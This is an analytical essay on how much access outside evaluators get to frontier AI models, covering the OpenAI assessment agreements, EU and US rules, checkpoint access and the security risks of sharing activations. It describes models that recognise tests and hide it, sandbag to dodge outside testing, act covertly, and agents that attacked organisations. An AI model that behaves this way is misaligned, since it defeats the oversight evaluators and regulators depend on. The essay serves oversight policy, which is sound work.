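Many critics compare the agreements with Altman's promise. The assessments are short and cover areas that OpenAI agreed to in advance, and OpenAI must approve the staff whom assessors interview. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

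In its agreement with METR, OpenAI narrowed the task METR had proposed in October, which was an alignment assessment to establish the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. Under that proposal, outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreement is "less expansive" than the proposal, which describes a broad survey of misalignment.

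Within the chosen training run, though, METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run, which doesn't look like an attempt to steer METR towards something trivial. The work could produce a sound answer about that run but leave METR unable to say much about OpenAI's other models.

Limits on contact with staff are harder to defend on these grounds. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a safety test is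 misleading therefore couldn't have that conversation without OpenAI knowing.

Access to staff messages is a harder request. The messages could show that staff had doubts about a test before any outsider asked about it, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the same channels may contain personal information and unrelated business plans. Assessors could get some of the benefit by searching channels about particular tests or incidents, but the current terms offer no access to Slack.

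The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers has made the restrictions look worse. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. All three had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, and one, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. It isn't clear from public accounts whether the dismissals were justified, but they may make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

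All three see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called that promise an "awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI responds that embedded assessments have no established standards and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Boise State Public Radio also reports that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

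This is a fair defence of starting small, and even some critics consider the four projects worthwhile. But it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September, and the absence of standards doesn't prevent a company from giving assessors more access than any standard would require.

Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI raises a different concern about independence. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work for OpenAI may be useful, but it is more like a contractor's than an auditor's, because Goodfire is helping the company that built the models it is examining.

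### Would continuous assessment be better?

In a paper from the policy research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded assessments be continuous. Evaluators would have the same access as a developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

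The main argument is that findings go out of date because developers keep changing their models and what those models can access. A conclusion that was sound in March may be wrong by May. If evaluators spend three weeks of every thirteen inside a company, a change at a random time has a 77% chance of falling between visits. The evaluators would then return five weeks later on average, and a harmful change could do a lot of damage in that time.

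Developers could reduce the delay by inviting evaluators back after a serious incident or a major change. But outsiders often can't see these events, so they would depend on the developer to report them promptly. A permanent team would be more likely to notice them itself. It would also already know the systems and have its legal agreements in place, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had to discover gaps in their data during visits of a few days.

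There is less evidence for giving evaluators continuous access than for letting them work inside developers. Of the two engagements that Charnock and colleagues use as examples, one lasted three weeks and the other six days. Both show that outsiders can learn useful things on site, but the investigation at OpenAI shows that a fixed period can be too short. Letting an assessment run until the evaluators have answered their questions might solve that problem without making access permanent. Charnock and colleagues accept this as an interim option, but don't consider it equivalent to continuous access.

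They support their case with examples from other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners maintain a permanent presence at the largest American banks. These examples show that companies can host outsiders for years and still protect sensitive information. But those inspectors and examiners work for public authorities with legal powers. An AI evaluator under a voluntary agreement needs the host's continued consent, so the evaluator has more to lose from a damaging report the longer it stays.

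Charnock and colleagues recognise that long contact with a developer could weaken evaluators' independence. They suggest that members of the evaluator's staff who don't work at the developer should periodically review the embedded team's findings. This could catch judgements that have become too favourable to the developer, but it wouldn't help with evidence that the reviewers aren't allowed to see.

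Continuous work would also require many more qualified people, particularly if developers protect trade secrets by barring their embedded evaluators from working at other companies. Such a rule would make it harder to compare developers. METR could compare four companies in its Frontier Risk Report partly because it worked with all of them.

Lawsuits could make companies more reluctant too. A court may order an evaluator to hand over records, as one ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A permanent team would collect a lot of material that a court might demand. California sued OpenAI the same week as the company's announcement, and ITPro reports that the complaint concerns the Hugging Face incident and dozens of others. Company lawyers have an understandable reason to worry about this, but it is a weak reason for the public to want less scrutiny.

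### What training checkpoints would add

The part of the GovAI proposal most relevant to test detection is access to checkpoints from throughout training. Scheming may increase partway through a run and then disappear from view as the model stops writing out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator who saw only the released version would miss this. Some invented results show what a series of checkpoints could reveal:

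| Share of training completed | Covert actions in a test | Runs that mention being tested | Tests the model identifies when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 3% | 60% |
| 50% | 9% | 12% | 70% |
| 75% | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 1% | 2% | 88% |

On its own, the final checkpoint looks good because it rarely acts covertly or mentions being tested. The earlier checkpoints are more worrying, because the model at one point acted covertly in 9% of runs, and it kept getting better at identifying tests even as it stopped mentioning them. Training may have removed the tendency to act covertly, or taught the model to hide it during tests.

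Evaluators can't tell from the series which of these happened, but they can use it to decide where to look. They could inspect the tasks and rewards from the last quarter of training for anything that penalised remarks about tests. They could also compare activations from the last two checkpoints, or fine-tune each checkpoint on invented documents that describe an opportunity to misbehave unobserved and see whether either acts on what it has learned. Charnock and colleagues suggest both white-box access to checkpoints and this kind of fine-tuning.

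Much of this could happen without a permanent team on site. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers can provide checkpoints cheaply through an API, as they do finished models, and that evaluators can test them while training continues. Developers could also start by running evaluators' tests on their own checkpoints. On-site work is more useful for inspecting training data and reward systems, which companies are reluctant to share externally. Evaluators could therefore ask for checkpoints now, without waiting for an agreement on continuous assessment.

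OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and METR already include some checkpoints, so they offer a partial trial of the idea. But a developer could share two genuine checkpoints, those in the first and last rows of the table, and still leave out everything suspicious. Evaluators therefore need to choose the checkpoints themselves, or at least receive them at regular intervals.

Evaluators also need suitable tests. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations didn't detect severe misalignment in a checkpoint of a reward-seeking model it called "Hacker-Opus", but the same checkpoint showed a strong tendency to join in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack.

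## What access do laws and standards require?

Developers have mostly decided evaluators' access through contracts, but laws and standards could set a minimum that no contract can undercut. The European Union comes closest to setting one, because its rules mention both activations and models that detect tests. American state laws mostly concern what developers publish and whether they follow it.

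### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. These companies must evaluate their models and reduce the risks. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

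The Code's glossary gives, as an example of deception, a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing or otherwise undermining oversight". The Code also lists a model's ability to tell when it is being evaluated among the capabilities that could create systemic risk.

Appendix 3.2 also requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives them during an evaluation, for instance by sandbagging. Its examples are fine-tuning, better prompts and suitable tools. It doesn't mention probes or steering, but the list isn't exhaustive.

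Evaluations must also have external validity, meaning their results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. If a signatory later learns something that materially undermines this validity, it must update its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show what a test involves but reveal little about rare behaviour. If all five look fine, a bad behaviour could occur in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence.

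### Do outsiders get the same access as the developer's staff?

Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists what "model evaluation teams" should receive. They need adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, reasoning traces and logits (the raw scores the model converts into word probabilities). They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data, past test results and enough computing power. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

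Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators and to give them adequate access, information, time and other resources "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". It has no separate list for these evaluators.

Apollo Research and the Future of Life Institute interpret Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 differently. Apollo says the list in Appendix 3.4 applies to in-house evaluators, and wants official guidelines on what Appendix 3.5 requires for outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) combines the two appendices and gives activations and gradients as examples of the access outside evaluators will receive.

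The text supports the institute's view that the two appendices should be read together. Besides the cross-reference, Appendix 3.4 has a rule about staffing for independent external evaluators, which would be odd in a list meant only for employees. But the Code doesn't guarantee anyone access to activations, because the words "as appropriate" qualify the list for both employees and external evaluators.

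A signatory can also skip outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when it can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The second is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the model must score at most negligibly higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, so a model that deliberately underperformed could help its developer avoid outside testing. The Code reduces this risk by requiring properly conducted benchmarks and ruling out models with known differences that would make them more dangerous, but outsiders might not check the results.

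The requirement to share reasoning traces is clearer after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with their reasoning traces where available. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. That is better protection than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. But the measure doesn't list activations among the things evaluators must receive, and results that arrive after release can't inform the decision to release the model.

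### What counts as "appropriate" access?

The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Signatories can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Best practice is what developers of models that pose systemic risk accept as the best way to handle those risks. The state of the art goes beyond best practice and means the forefront of research, governance and technology.

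In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) that correspond to these terms. Each includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, checkpoints, reduced-safeguard versions, reasoning traces, and control over whether filters are on | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
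| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, and the filters' responses | The model's tool connections and settings, and detailed descriptions of how the developer tested it | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, and direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

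Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit a step change in capability when the release decision depends on the results. They think developers could provide AL2 today without serious security risks.

They consider AL1 the minimum under the Code, partly because signatories must share reasoning traces and reduced-safeguard versions after release, and sharing them beforehand probably carries similar risks. This is a sensible inference, but the Code doesn't state the minimum so plainly. AL1 would be a big change in practice, because most pre-release tests have lasted far less than 20 business days.

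Placing activations in AL3 is more debatable. Charnock and colleagues put them beyond the state of the art because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. By that reasoning, developers could keep activations out of the state of the art by refusing to share them. The Code's definition refers to the forefront of research, whoever does it. Anthropic has since used activations and steering in its own assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so there is a good case that activation-based methods are now state of the art under this definition for finding awareness of testing that a model doesn't mention.

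A developer could reply that activations aren't "necessary". Donnelly and colleagues found that most probes were little better than chance at predicting whether their model recognized a test, and more realistic tests might resolve the doubt at less risk. This argument is reasonable, but it would be weak from a developer whose own staff had used activations for the same purpose.

Charnock and colleagues expect their access levels to change and acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. While it was still a draft, lobbyists objected to its emphasis on grey-box and white-box access and asked for more flexible arrangements. Official guidelines could settle much of the dispute, particularly if they specified which kinds of suspicion make access to activations necessary.

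### The Commission's own power to test models

The European Commission can evaluate AI models itself instead of relying on evaluators whom developers choose. *Article 92*, in the Commission's online edition of the AI Act, gives two grounds for doing so. The AI Office can check whether a company complies with the Act if the information it requested is insufficient, or it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

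The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted in July, goes into much more detail. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it may include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model
- every level of access that the company gives its employees

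Inspecting the system state would most naturally include reading activations, and modifying it would include steering. The rules on access don't mention test detection, but they would let the Commission use the main methods for investigating it. The Commission can also make a company switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This could help keep the tests useful, because a company can't train later models on tests it hasn't seen.

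These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that refuse access risk fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In May, the Commission still depended on developers to offer access. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not given it access to Claude Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

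So far, the Commission has reportedly used its enforcement powers only to request information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests it sent to leading developers in late August as the first use of those powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered safety matters, including independent external evaluations, and that another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The requests are legally binding, but companies answer them with information and documents, without giving anyone access to a model.

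In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents in which their agents attacked other organisations. Insufficient answers could lead to an evaluation, but none of these reports describes one.

It is also unclear how early the Commission can step in. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Punto Informatico reports that some of them think the Act covers only models already on the market. It also quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing unless a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that interpretation, the Commission would have trouble demanding access to an early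 checkpoint or to a model that a company uses only internally.

Finding suitable experts could be difficult too. When judging an expert's independence, the European Commission must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but many of the people who know most about testing frontier models will have them. METR and Apollo Research, for example, both have agreements with OpenAI.

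### American rules and the difference between an audit and a test

Most of the American rules concern the company more than the model. A compliance audit checks whether a company has followed the law or its own policies, while a model evaluation tests what the model can do or tends to do.

Suppose a company's policy is to run a sabotage test before every release and have a senior employee review the results. An auditor could confirm that the company did both, and the company would pass. The audit would be accurate, but the model could still be dangerous if it behaved well only because it recognised the test. Conversely, a company that ignores its policies may still produce a safe model.

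Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives outside evaluators a right to examine a model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't mention test detection, but developers must report to the state some incidents in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

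Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted in Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments. The audits start in 2028. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. If a developer had promised in its framework to examine activations for signs of test awareness, an auditor could check whether it did. The audit requirement doesn't oblige the auditor to repeat that examination or the developer to promise it.

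As introduced in 2025, two other California bills addressed who checks AI models. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Trustworthy auditors would make audits more useful, but neither bill, as introduced, gave a particular evaluator the right to access a model's internals. The FRONTIER Act is still only a federal proposal, so evaluators can't rely on it.

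The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories promised to hire external auditors, who could get deep access, but each company negotiates the terms with its own auditor, and evaluators have no legal way to enforce the commitment.

Apollo Research argues that test awareness could undermine the objectives of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That may be a good reason to amend these laws, but an evaluator can't use a law's objectives to demand access that the law doesn't require.

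### Voluntary standards

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, they should also get the model's system prompt, the developer's own test results, and information about training and known vulnerabilities.

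This condition depends on what the evaluator is testing. Someone testing whether a model can write malware may need only its outputs, while someone testing whether it hides that it recognizes tests may need its activations. AEF-1 is more specific about fine-tuning, which it recommends where users can fine-tune the model themselves. That makes sense for predicting misuse, but fine-tuning can also expose sandbagging in models that users can't fine-tune.

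*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Unlike the compliance audits in Illinois, the proposed audits would both verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but this wouldn't by itself rule out deception by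 its model.

Brundage and colleagues say auditors' access should include model internals, in proportion to the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. An auditor with full access to activations might still provide little assurance if the company had chosen the checkpoint and supplied the comparison data. The assurance levels therefore complement the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, which describe only what an evaluator receives.

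Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to include the assumptions behind them and to lapse when those assumptions fail. For example, a favourable finding might depend on the assumption that the model didn't recognise the sabotage tests. If later work on the model's activations showed that it had recognised them, the finding would lapse, even though the model hadn't changed.

### A request for activations

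In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator is testing a closed model shortly before its release in the EU. In 1% of runs, the model mentions that it is being tested, but when asked, it correctly identifies 85% of the same tests. The evaluator suspects unverbalised awareness and asks for activations to train a probe. The developer has signed the Code but offers only reasoning traces.

The evaluator could argue from the Code as follows:

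1. Outside evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception.
2. Outside evaluators must have adequate access to do this.
3. Adequate access includes activations where appropriate.
4. Activations are appropriate here because traces can't reveal awareness that the model doesn't write down.

The developer would probably dispute the last step. It could argue that probes are too unreliable, or that recognising a test isn't deception unless the model acts on it. The evaluator's request would be stronger if there were evidence that the model's behaviour changes when there are cues that it is being tested, or if the developer's own team had already examined activations.

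Even a good argument might not get the evaluator access, because the Code consists of commitments by the developer and gives the evaluator no right to enforce them. It does make a refusal more visible, since the developer's report to the AI Office must describe the access it gave to its own teams and to outsiders. The other instruments would help less, apart from the Commission's own power:

| Instrument | Who could ask for activations? | Basis for the request |
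|---|---|---|
| EU Code, before release | The outside evaluator | Arguable, but the evaluator can't enforce it |
| EU Code, after release | Evaluators who meet the developer's published criteria | Weak, since the listed access covers model versions and traces |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or its appointed experts | Strong for a model on the EU market, disputed before release |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No outside evaluator | None |
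| Illinois' SB 315 | A compliance auditor, from 2028 | Could check a promise to examine activations |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Whatever their contract provides |
| AEF-1 | An evaluator who follows the standard | Good grounds to ask, without legal force |
| Assurance levels | An auditor | Depends on the audit's scope and level, without legal force |

The evaluator's best chance may therefore be to persuade the Commission to demand the activations. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the Commission could then make that demand once the Act applied to the model. But the evaluator may not be free to share the evidence with the panel, because the Code requires outside evaluators to protect any commercially confidential information they need for their work.

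## How much access is enough, and what does it put at risk?

Whether evaluators need a model's activations depends on what they are trying to find out and what they could have instead. Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying access to the model, the number of queries, and computing power together.

### Three audits with different resources

Goyal and colleagues trained a small neural network to act as the auditor. At the lowest level of access, it received only the audited model's final answer. The next level added the model's raw scores or word probabilities, and further levels added its hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured computing power by the size of the auditing network, and trained the network 64 times for every combination of the three resources.

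| Task | Models audited | What the auditor had to work out | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | How far the model's average predictions for two groups differ | Queries and computing power |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Whether the developer reported the model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different one | Access |
| Lie detection | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Whether a reply was a lie | Access, mainly the first hidden layer the auditor could see |

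The fairness result makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. For all but the smallest auditing networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

For the manipulation task, the researchers swapped the model's answer for its answer to a similar input, which it had classified the opposite way with about the same confidence. An auditor who saw only final answers had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, regardless of the other two resources. On average, raw scores added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, perhaps because it retains information about the input that later layers lose.

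In the lie-detection task, a user asked whether a statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The auditor didn't see the system prompt. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Making the auditing network 25 times as large added at most 0.035.

### Trading one resource for another

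An evaluator who can't get one combination of resources may be able to ask for another that produces equally good audits. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the lie detector's average AUROC was 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, it was 0.90, so thirty times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC was 0.98.

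How well extra data can substitute for deeper access differs between models. Using only the text of the replies, the auditor scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. For Mistral, more data could fully replace access to the hidden layers. A rule about access that suits one model may therefore require too much or too little for another. In the manipulation task, no number of queries could make up for seeing only the final answers.

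More access also helped less when the auditor was tested on kinds of lies it had not trained on. With full access and all the data, its average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the others. In one of these, a model under pressure from a potentially harmful question chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The auditor did no better than chance on these lies for Llama and Mistral, and access to the hidden layers made it slightly worse than access to word probabilities alone. Goyal and colleagues suggest that it had learned details specific to the kind of lie it trained on.

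### Why these results don't settle the question for frontier models

None of the three tasks measured whether a model recognised a test. The small classifiers take five numbers as input and have three hidden layers, so they can't recognise one. The language models are much closer to real systems, but they were prompted to lie, and the researchers knew which replies were lies. Nobody has equivalent labels showing when an ordinary model is aware of being tested.

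Test awareness could also change how far extra queries can substitute for deeper access. More queries help in a fairness audit because each answer provides new information about the averages, but repeating a test that the model recognises adds little.

The study also looked only at methods that read a model's internals. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging may get more from fine-tuning, and one who suspects hidden awareness may want to try steering. Other auditing methods might also have done better with the same resources, so the results don't show the most that any level of access could achieve.

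A developer could get more relevant numbers by repeating the experiment on a version of its own model trained to show a visible habit during tests. The habit would provide the missing labels, as the added symbol did for Donnelly and colleagues. The results still might not apply to awareness that the model had acquired by itself.

### What each kind of access puts at risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of the security risks. It was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. The paper's main product is an Access–Risk Matrix, developed through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consultations with individual experts. Across both, the researchers consulted 39 people from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and cybersecurity.

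A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means that it helps meaningfully, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. The ratings therefore don't show how likely a harm is or how much it would cost. Five of the matrix's eight rows and five of its eight columns bear most directly on evaluators' requests:

| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
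|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because a rival can collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. But the matrix is too coarse for some of the most important requests. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, and its theft rating is high because someone could copy the weights. An evaluator who receives only a probe's scores never has the weights. "Changing internals" covers both steering, which lasts only while the model runs, and permanent changes to the weights. Steering a separate copy of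 the model can't plant a backdoor in the version that customers use.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical, but others have precedents. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and nobody could recall it after that.

Training methods can be as valuable as model weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An evaluator who deletes a developer's files will still remember its training methods, which is why developers worry about people who work with several companies in turn.

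An intruder could misuse a reduced-safeguard model without stealing it. Anyone with an evaluator's password could use it on the developer's servers to get help that the public version would refuse. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and passwords that expire automatically.

The matrix leaves out the staff time that access takes, which matters even though it isn't a security risk. Someone has to build the interfaces, vet the evaluators, answer their questions and review what they want to take away. Before a release, these may be the same people who are finishing the model. Strict security requirements also take up evaluators' time, and a small non-profit may find them harder to meet than a large consultancy would.

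### Evaluators have secrets too

The matrix has no column for another risk, that the developer learns the evaluator's tests. Bucknall and colleagues call the combined difficulty a mutual privacy problem. In their notation, M is the model's owner and E is the evaluator. P is what each wants to keep private, and R is what each needs from the other. The problem arises when both of these overlaps contain something:

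P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Activations could belong to the first overlap, because the developer wants to keep them private and the evaluator needs them. Test prompts could belong to the second. Even if the developer has no interest in the prompts themselves, it may want to watch the evaluator's work to make sure nobody is stealing the model or breaking the agreed rules.

Exposed tests lose value because later models may learn the answers, or what such tests look like, if the prompts enter their training data. The developer could also tune a model to do well on the exact measure an evaluator uses. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose software recognised official emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position, and reduced the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when an evaluator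 is running a test and controls the system that answers.

Evaluators who test a model through a developer's API have little protection against the developer keeping their test questions. Some developers offer a service that retains no data, but evaluators may have no way to confirm that it doesn't. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back the fully private set.

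### How to share access more safely

A developer can run an evaluator's analysis on its own servers and return only the results. Limiting how much data can leave the servers makes this safer. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the evaluator can download one gigabyte a day. Copying the weights would take almost three years. A probe that scores every word in 10,000 transcripts of 5,000 words each would produce only about 0.2 gigabytes of scores. But the raw activations for those words, from a single layer with 10,000 numbers per word, would take up about a terabyte, as much as the whole model. The evaluator would therefore have to train the probe on the developer's servers.

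An interface like this protects the developer much better than the evaluator. Whoever runs the servers can record the test prompts, and one proposal that Bucknall and colleagues discuss requires the developer to read and approve all the evaluator's code. The developer still takes some risk, because results can leak details of the model. Researchers have shown that word probabilities can reveal the size of a closed model's hidden layers, and raw activations would show it immediately.

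Secure enclaves could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer where programs run on data that the machine's operator can't see. In principle, neither side would see what the other had put in. But an early demonstration could run only benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, considered enclaves the most promising way to protect such inputs, but didn't know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. That was in March 2025, and the technology may have improved since. An enclave that could handle a frontier model would also need to support open-ended work, because an evaluator who finds something odd needs to change the experiment.

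Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site work for security but thought it would not be feasible without a global authority, because governments might fear espionage. They suggested voluntary visits in the meantime, and METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 later showed that such visits are possible. Evaluators who use company devices that never leave the building can study sensitive material without taking copies. But they can still remember what they saw, and the company can record every test they run on its machines.

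Vetting and logging are easier to introduce because other industries already use them. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening evaluators, recording their sessions and checking regularly for accounts that should have been closed. But a developer with a complete record of a session could see the evaluator's tests. The logs could instead go to a neutral intermediary, who would tell the developer only whether the evaluator had broken the rules. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using an intermediary who can see both sides' work. This needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the same organisation.

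A simpler improvement would be to give every version of a model an arbitrary identification number. People could then check whether the developer had released the version that evaluators tested, without learning anything about how the model works. They would have to trust the developer to label versions honestly, though cryptography might eventually remove that need.

### Depth or independence?

Most of these remedies leave the developer in charge of the machines. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluators need to be able to run and repeat their tests and to keep working over time, as well as being free to reach and publish conclusions.

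Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control what it ran on never had more than partial independence. In one joint test, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running the models. None of these cases involved evaluators embedded in a company, but the distinction between designing a test and controlling what it runs on applies there too. A team with company laptops may design excellent experiments but be unable to repeat them once it leaves.

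Outsiders with ordinary access are easier to replace and can check one another's work. Suppose ten groups each have a 20% chance of finding a certain problem, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

With these invented numbers, the ten groups and the embedded team are about equally good, but they fail for different reasons. The ten groups may share a blind spot. If there is a 50% chance that the model recognises all their tests and hides the problem, their combined chance of finding it falls from about 90% to about 45%. The embedded team has a 60% chance of finding the problem, but its finding may never become public. If there is a 30% chance of that, the chance that the public learns of the problem from the team is 42%.

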